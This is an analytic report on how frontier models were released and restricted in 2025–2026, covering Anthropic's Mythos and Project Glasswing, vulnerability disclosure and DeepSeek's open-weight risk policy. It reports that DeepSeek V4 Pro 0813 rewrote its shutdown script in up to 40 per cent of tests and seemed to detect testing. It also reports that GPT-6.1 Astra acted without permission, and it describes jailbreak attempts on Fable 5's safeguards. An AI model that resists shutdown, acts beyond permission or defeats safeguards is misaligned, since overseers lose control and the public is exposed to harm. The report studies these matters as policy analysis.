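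Even a good biology test measures an easier substitute for the real danger. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions about steps where an attacker might get stuck. To find out whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, researchers would have to recruit people, train them in safety and watch them work on a similar but harmless task. That could easily take longer than the July postponement.

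The baseline can also change during a delay. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, the day Altman postponed gpt-oss for the second time. Wallace and colleagues could include it in their comparison, but SecureBio had already finished its tests. Waiting often lowers a release's marginal risk simply because a competitor publishes something in the meantime. The release would then add less harm, but the model itself would not necessarily be safer.

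The estimate starts to go out of date after release, because people can apply later methods to the gpt-oss weights for as long as copies exist. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small sets of training data, and noted that other researchers had got better results by splitting tasks among several agents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about DeepSeek-R1, arguing that no one can tell from a comparison at release how much harm a model will eventually cause.

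It recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continued monitoring, for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter checks for those that are much less capable. This would spare small groups such as Marin the expense of a full study. But closed models are improving too, and by late 2026 a model several months behind the best of them could still be very good at hacking. The amount of testing should therefore also depend on what the model can do.

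Developers can leave a safety margin for later techniques. If better tools have typically raised a model's score on a test by ten points in the year after its release, a developer could require the worst-case version to score at least ten points below the danger level before it publishes the weights. It could also repeat the test every few months on the published model. If the result was bad, it couldn't recall the weights, but it could warn defenders and be more careful with the next model.

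## Claude Mythos Preview, announced before it was generally available

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes acted without permission. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it was more worried about what people would do with the model, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let only about 50 organizations use it, so that they could make software safer.

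Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published one without making the model commercially available.

Information about the model had already leaked in March, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026). A leaked draft blog post described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. Some people therefore knew the model existed before Anthropic chose to explain it.

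### Why Anthropic wanted defenders to go first

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

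Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers were likely to reach it too. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared the models to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software large amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. In the short run, attackers could gain more from the models, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to repair many. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before similar models became widely available.

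Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but wanted to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had better safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got Mythos Preview |
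| 2 June | Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5; Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Everyone lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government let some trusted partners have Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored both models |
| 1 September | The public got Fable 5.1; Mythos 5.1 stayed restricted |
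| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access |

### The same model, with and without safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. With Fable 5, separate AI systems look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and admitted that these systems would sometimes catch harmless requests. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which answers questions about hacking.

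Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. These results are good evidence that the safeguards were hard to break, but the timing of the release was odd. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later without explaining what had changed, though it may have been finishing its tests that week.

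On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the suspected jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop all releases of leading models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

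The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Both models were available again on 1 July.

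Anthropic could withdraw both models almost at once because it had never published their weights. The episode also changed who decided which users got access. In April Anthropic had chosen the first users itself, as OpenAI had chosen its early partners for GPT-2. By late June the US government was approving the users of Mythos 5, and OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners.

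As of December 2026, anyone can use Fable 5.2, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two are again the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 ended when everyone could download the full model. Anthropic has given no date for lifting the restrictions on Mythos and may keep them as long as the unrestricted version is dangerous.

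### How much software did people repair?

Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the people who maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a public dashboard, and Openwall (2026) has a copy of the May totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
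| Share patched | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, because Anthropic sent reports faster than maintainers could deal with them. Between the two dates maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

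The backlog of real, serious flaws is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without having outside experts check them first. On the other hand, a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations. Its models had also flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside experts had checked only 6,376 of them.

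Companies with paid staff did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, but gives no total for those fixed.

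According to the same update, companies had patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Many software projects therefore needed people to write and check repairs more than they needed a better model for finding flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. For these projects, fixing a bug was now harder than finding one, the reverse of what Torvalds had told Raymond in the 1990s.

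The head start was also short for volunteer maintainers with dozens of reports to read. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, although maintainers normally had 90 days to fix a flaw. The head start continued after that release because Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking ability. But Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards.

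### Objections to the restricted release

Project Glasswing favoured large companies. Some launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and got early use of a tool that their smaller competitors lacked. At first, partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme, even when those findings could have helped outsiders. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed this rule to let partners share findings and tools with anyone if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

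Anthropic replied that repairing widely used software protects everyone who depends on it. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to begin with browsers, operating systems and power companies. But those repairs do less to protect a small hospital that runs its own software, which no partner had a reason to check. In August Anthropic started a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The money could pay for repairs that maintainers were struggling to make, so it may help more than wider access to the model.

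The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought the programme was mainly good publicity, calling it a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched, while Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. The security company XBOW found it significantly better than all existing models on a test of attacking websites. But these tests mostly measured attacking, and Schneier's claim was about finding flaws. Mozilla reported on finding flaws, but compared Mythos Preview only with an earlier Anthropic model. Schneier could therefore be right about finding flaws, even though the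 model was unusually good at exploiting them.

Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him. He and Schneier could both be right, since a restriction can be good publicity and also prevent harm.

Competitors were close behind, which limited how much Anthropic could achieve alone. By May, according to Tech Brew, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were already offering large organizations their own counterparts to Mythos. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a broad release but initially limited the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Competition therefore did not immediately make those abilities public.

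### Telling the maintainer first

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence in April because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. Describing the rest would have told attackers where to look. It instead followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in computer security:

1. Someone finds a flaw and checks that it is real. Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce many of its models' findings.
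2. The finder privately tells the maintainer, who starts work on a patch.
3. The finder waits until the maintainer publishes the patch, or until a deadline, usually 90 days after the report.
4. If there is a patch, the finder usually waits about another 45 days before publishing technical details, so that people have time to install it.

The deadline keeps a maintainer from ignoring the problem forever, but it can expose users. In 2015, according to Tech Brew, Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software under its 90-day rule before Microsoft had a patch ready. By contrast, Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, according to a June count by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

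Publishing a patch can also disclose the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what changed. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could do it alone, and that it built one complicated attack in under a day for less than $2,000. People who install updates slowly are now in more danger.

For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and sets a target of seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November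 had no known patch, so a strict 30-day rule could make many of them public while attackers could still use them. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending it many reports, and whether it keeps that promise may matter more than the deadline's length.

### Proving a finding exists without revealing it

Anthropic published hashes of findings it had to keep secret, so that outsiders could check some of its claims later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different one. A good hash function makes it impractical to recover the file from the string or to find two files that give the same string.

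Suppose Maya wants to prove she can predict the winner of an eight-player chess tournament, but doesn't want to discourage the other seven players. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

1. Before the tournament, Maya writes "Tom will win, 83 violet kettles 5106". The words after the comma are random.
2. She puts the sentence through a public hash function and posts the result, 7c1e09, where everyone can see it.
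3. After the tournament, she posts the sentence itself.
4. Anyone can put the sentence through the same function. If the result is 7c1e09, Maya wrote it before the tournament.

If Ana wins, Maya can't change "Tom" to "Ana", because the new sentence would give a different hash, such as e250b7. Without the random words, someone could work out her prediction by calculating the hashes of "Tom will win", "Ana will win" and the other six possibilities, and seeing which one matched. Even a space in the wrong place would change the hash, so Maya has to keep an exact copy.

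Anthropic does the same with a document that describes the flaw, where it is in the code and how to reproduce it. The document is detailed enough to be very hard to guess. In April Anthropic published 15 hashes, and by 2 November its public disclosure ledger had 7,349. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what the company reveals at each stage. Before Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, readers can see only the hash and a date. After the report, they can also see how serious Anthropic's model and any outside reviewers think the flaw is. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and publishes the document, so that anyone can check it against the hash.

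A hash proves that a file existed, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files could even be empty. Anthropic takes the date next to each hash from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash appeared online. Outsiders can be sure only that Anthropic had the document by the day someone else could have copied the hash.

Someone could also cheat by publishing many hashes and later revealing only the impressive findings. Maya could post eight hashes, one for each player, and reveal only the winner. Anthropic reduces this problem by keeping every hash on the ledger and marking the ones it withdraws, so readers can see how many did not work out.

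Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger for VulnCheck nearly five months after the project began. He found 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. The dashboard listed 421 patches at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger. Others had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows one drawback of keeping findings in a queue.

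Garrity also found that Anthropic's model had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. In April Anthropic had reported that experts it paid agreed exactly with the model's ratings for 89 per cent of 198 findings. The maintainers' ratings are probably a better guide, because maintainers know how people use their software, although some may play down their own mistakes. Outsiders could make this comparison only after Anthropic revealed the ratings, so the staged disclosure eventually allowed some independent checking.

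Developers could use hashes for safety tests too. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for gpt-oss in advance but did not share them. If it had published a hash of the thresholds before testing, it could have kept them private and later proved that it hadn't changed them.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

Telling the maintainer first works less well when the flaw is in mathematics that thousands of programs share. In July, Anthropic was able to publish two discoveries of this kind in detail. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use.

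Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog by a cryptographer, notes that outsiders could easily check the attack on HAWK by running the code, which recovers secret keys in a few hours. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but a human expert still has to check that it proves the right claim.

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, this time affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always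 Existed* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected. They had told the government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the algorithms.

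As with Project Glasswing, the companies looked for weaknesses early to give defenders time to act. But no single maintainer can repair a mathematical weakness, because banks, websites, phone makers and governments all have to switch to different algorithms, which usually takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would therefore make little sense, and the companies gave no date for publishing the details.

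A rival laboratory learns from even a vague announcement that there is something to find and that AI models can find it. EleutherAI similarly argued that most of the damage from GPT-3 came from showing that the approach worked. But if the companies had said nothing, few organizations would have hurried to change their algorithms. Two laboratories had already made such discoveries separately, so others could probably do the same without a hint, which strengthens the case for giving a warning over staying silent.

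Unlike with HAWK, outsiders could not check the discoveries, because they did not know the methods or the algorithms. They had to take the word of the companies and the US government.

Investors had to guess which systems were at risk. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Bitcoin was especially exposed because its owners authorize payments using a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected it. On 5 December, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but The Rupture Brief reported that it had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

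The companies could have calmed people by listing more of the algorithms that were safe, but each one they ruled out would have left attackers with fewer to study. The contradictory warnings of 2 December would have been easier to avoid, because the government and the companies could have agreed on one description of the danger before anyone published.

Anthropic and OpenAI also published no hashes with their statement, although Anthropic had been using them since April. A hash of each company's findings would not have helped attackers in practice. Once the details were safe to publish, it would have let outsiders check what each company knew on 5 December, unless the weakness was in the hash function itself.

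## DeepSeek, from frequent experimental releases to conditions on open weights

Anyone may download the weights of DeepSeek's main models, so DeepSeek can't switch the models off for everyone, as Anthropic could with Fable 5, whose weights it had never published. The company is based in Hangzhou, China, and belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, which founded it in 2023. It had released more than ten open models by February 2025, according to 至顶科技's *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025). The best known were V3, released on 26 December 2024, and R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, released on 20 January 2025. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sets conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable future models.

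### A week of code and an experimental model

From 24 to 28 February 2025, DeepSeek published some of its software every day. The first release sped up attention on Nvidia processors, and later ones dealt with arithmetic, file storage and sharing work between processors. DeepSeek said it already used this software in its online service, so it was publishing working tools quickly rather than unfinished ones. Outside developers added several of these tools to vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models.

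DeepSeek did not release the full program it uses to run its models. In *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* (2025), it explained that the program depended on internal systems and was built on an old, heavily modified copy of vLLM. DeepSeek's small research team could not maintain the program for the public, so the company offered to contribute individual features to existing projects.

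V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, was closer to an unfinished model. "Exp" stood for experimental, and DeepSeek presented it as a step towards a later design. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In V3.2-Exp, a small extra component quickly scored the earlier tokens, and the model made the full comparison only with the 2,048 that scored highest. With 128,000 earlier tokens, that is about one in 60. The total saving in computation was smaller because the extra component still had to score every earlier token, but DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half.

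DeepSeek had matched V3.2-Exp's training to that of its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, so that any difference between them would come from the new kind of attention. It kept the old model available for about two weeks so that users could compare the two. In November it corrected a mistake in its example code that could make V3.2-Exp perform worse. On 1 December, after outsiders had been using the new attention method for two months, DeepSeek released V3.2, a finished model that used the same method.

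The labels are less clear for 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026), and a new version, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August. Quasa's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Safety Depends on the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's notice described the model available in August as the production model, which suggests DeepSeek did not consider the April version final. An outside assessment found the August version substantially safer, but anyone who downloaded the April version can keep using it.

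DeepSeek has been much less open about how it makes its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information about how the company acquired its training data. When someone asked on GitHub for the name of its web crawler, nobody replied. In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for serious risks without publishing the results. Outsiders could study the weights soon after DeepSeek finished them, but had little of the development record that Ai2 or Marin provides.

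### A safety test three months after release

DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, to assess V4 Pro 0813 and publish what it found. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two had agreed on the fee in advance.

DeepSeek can add safety filters to its hosted service, but people who download the weights do not get them. Fan (范, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without the filters and in 12 per cent with them. When testers used jailbreaks adapted to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the filters recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 of those points.

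The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas that Concordia tested. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a real online target alone. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently outside tests.

Concordia published these results on 25 November, 104 days after DeepSeek released the weights, so they could influence only later decisions. It also tested the model through an API, so it did not measure what someone could achieve by training the weights further. OpenAI had measured this for gpt-oss before releasing it.

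### Three levels for each kind of risk

DeepSeek published its new policy eight days after Concordia's assessment. The 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. DeepSeek will approve hosted access and open weights separately, so a model may qualify only for hosted access.

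To decide whether to release a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. It does this separately for each kind of risk, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at hacking.

| Level | How the model compares in one risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
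| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, apply strict safeguards, consider a phased release and get a committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show a safety margin below the red line, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

Before DeepSeek publishes a model, it must test the model without the hosted service's filters. Cheng (程, 2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the tests address what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the risk enough. For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be an example.

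A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says the policy refers to red lines in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek has set no numerical limits, so its experts have to judge the distance and whether it is large enough. They also have to record how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the release adds to the risk, alone and combined with earlier releases.

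The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that test models independent of those that manage releases.

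DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can postpone the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

### A hypothetical model under the rules

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron and tests it in the four areas. The scores are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous abilities.

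| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 68 | 61 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 52 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

Heron scores lower than the open model on average but is better at hacking. DeepSeek can't publish weights that work for everything except hacking, so the L2 result determines what it has to do. Its experts study how close Heron is to the red line for cyberattacks, then the committee decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If they are not, DeepSeek could train the ability out of the model and test it again, or offer Heron only through its own service if the filters there reduce the risk enough.

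If Heron scored 80 for cyberattacks, it would be L3. Suppose the red line is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and Heron can complete half of such an attack. The experts would have to decide whether the missing half is a sufficient margin, given that others may later improve Heron with better tools or more training, and even careful experts could easily disagree.

Suppose Heron scores 68 again, but a competitor publishes an open model that scores 72 a week before Heron's planned release. Heron drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is just as good at hacking as before. This is a known weakness of judging models only by marginal risk. DeepSeek's promise to record the combined effect of releases may help, if someone is willing to stop an L1 release because of that record.

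V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been L1 in every area, since Concordia found it weaker than the best open models in all of them. But it rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of the tests. The levels depend on what a model can do, so DeepSeek would have to catch a bad tendency like this in the standard safety assessment, without the committee.

### When duties begin under EU law

The European Union's AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their developer is based. It mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so developers can usually test a private model for as long as they like.

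Supplying a model as part of a business is enough to put it on the market, even if it is free, and the Act's preamble mentions direct downloads as one way of supplying it. A model like V3.2-Exp would therefore probably count as on the market from the day DeepSeek posted the weights, despite its experimental label. A developer that wants more time for tests has to take that time before publishing.

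The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two if their weights, design and instructions for use are public. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so its models probably qualify. It would still have to publish the summary, which would be a considerable change because it has said little about its training data.

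Open-source models lose this exemption if they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses one if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and developers of models above it can argue that theirs is an exception.

The estimate used for Marin also works for DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

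6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

This is about a third of the threshold, and Marin's large model is also below it. A model with as many active parameters as V3 would reach the threshold after training on about 45 trillion tokens. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

The developer of a model above the threshold must test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach the threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this duty can begin before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, early contact matters particularly for open-source models because problems may be harder to correct after release.

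The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that had taken effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern uses such as hiring, so the postponement does not give developers of general-purpose models more time.

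### Did DeepSeek write its policy for Europe?

DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, and there is no direct evidence that it wrote the policy to comply with EU law, but the two have some close similarities. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's use of the term "systemic risk". DeepSeek's four kinds of risk also nearly match those in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, although the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also promises model cards that describe the training data, the tests and the reasons for each release, which would help it meet the Act's documentation requirements.

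Following the policy would not be enough to satisfy the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) shows that signatories must decide whether to release a model based on whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable, much as DeepSeek plans to do. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that they must also set "clear and measurable thresholds", whereas DeepSeek relies on its experts' judgement. DeepSeek may well have borrowed from the Code, but its red lines come from a Chinese framework, and it had domestic reasons to show that it was managing risk.

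### China's draft export controls

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent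 misuse.

The exemption helps people who already use DeepSeek's models, because a later rule would not restrict what is already public. It helps less with a new model, which is not public until DeepSeek releases it. If that model used a listed technology, DeepSeek might need a licence before posting the weights, which would give the government some control over the timing. Even a simplified procedure would make frequent experimental releases harder if each one needed its own application. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

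The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the draft as a sign that the government could stop open model releases but was not yet doing so. DeepSeek's policy and the draft both treat weights more strictly than hosted access. But a licence and a safety review can lead to different decisions, since a government that considers whether a model helps its own industry or its rivals might approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

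### Enforcement and competitors

Nobody yet knows whether DeepSeek will follow the policy when it conflicts with a release the company badly wants. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (刘, 2026) doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own promises when safety threatens their commercial interests. The committee consists mainly of DeepSeek staff, some from the product team, and nobody outside the company can overrule it.

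Other companies' records justify some of this doubt. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between what AI companies published about safety and what they did. They criticized the lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds, and DeepSeek's policy also lacks both.

The promised model cards will let outsiders compare DeepSeek's stated reasons with their own tests. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. It could at least publish a hash of that analysis before the release, as Anthropic does with software flaws.

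DeepSeek should also clarify whether its tests will include worst-case fine-tuning. Testing with the filters off shows only how the model behaves as downloaded, before any fine-tuning, so the experts could easily overestimate the safety margin.

DeepSeek's strictest rule, its promise to hold back L3 models, may seldom apply. AISI estimates that open models are still several months behind closed ones at hacking, so DeepSeek's next models are more likely to be L1 or L2 in that area. DeepSeek has therefore given up little so far by making the promise, though this could change if it catches up.

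Other developers of open models have not committed to following DeepSeek's rules. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December, the day after the policy came out, alongside news that Alibaba had openly released another model in its Qwen series. That model may have been harmless, but if DeepSeek withheld a dangerous model and a competitor released a similar one, the public would face much the same risk and DeepSeek would lose users.

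An agreement between governments could reduce this problem. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States and China would agree on safety standards more easily if both had leading open models, because each would be accepting similar limits. Hedlin wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars developing such models. This spending might help the countries reach an agreement, but until they did, it would also increase the number of developers who could each decide to publish a dangerous model.
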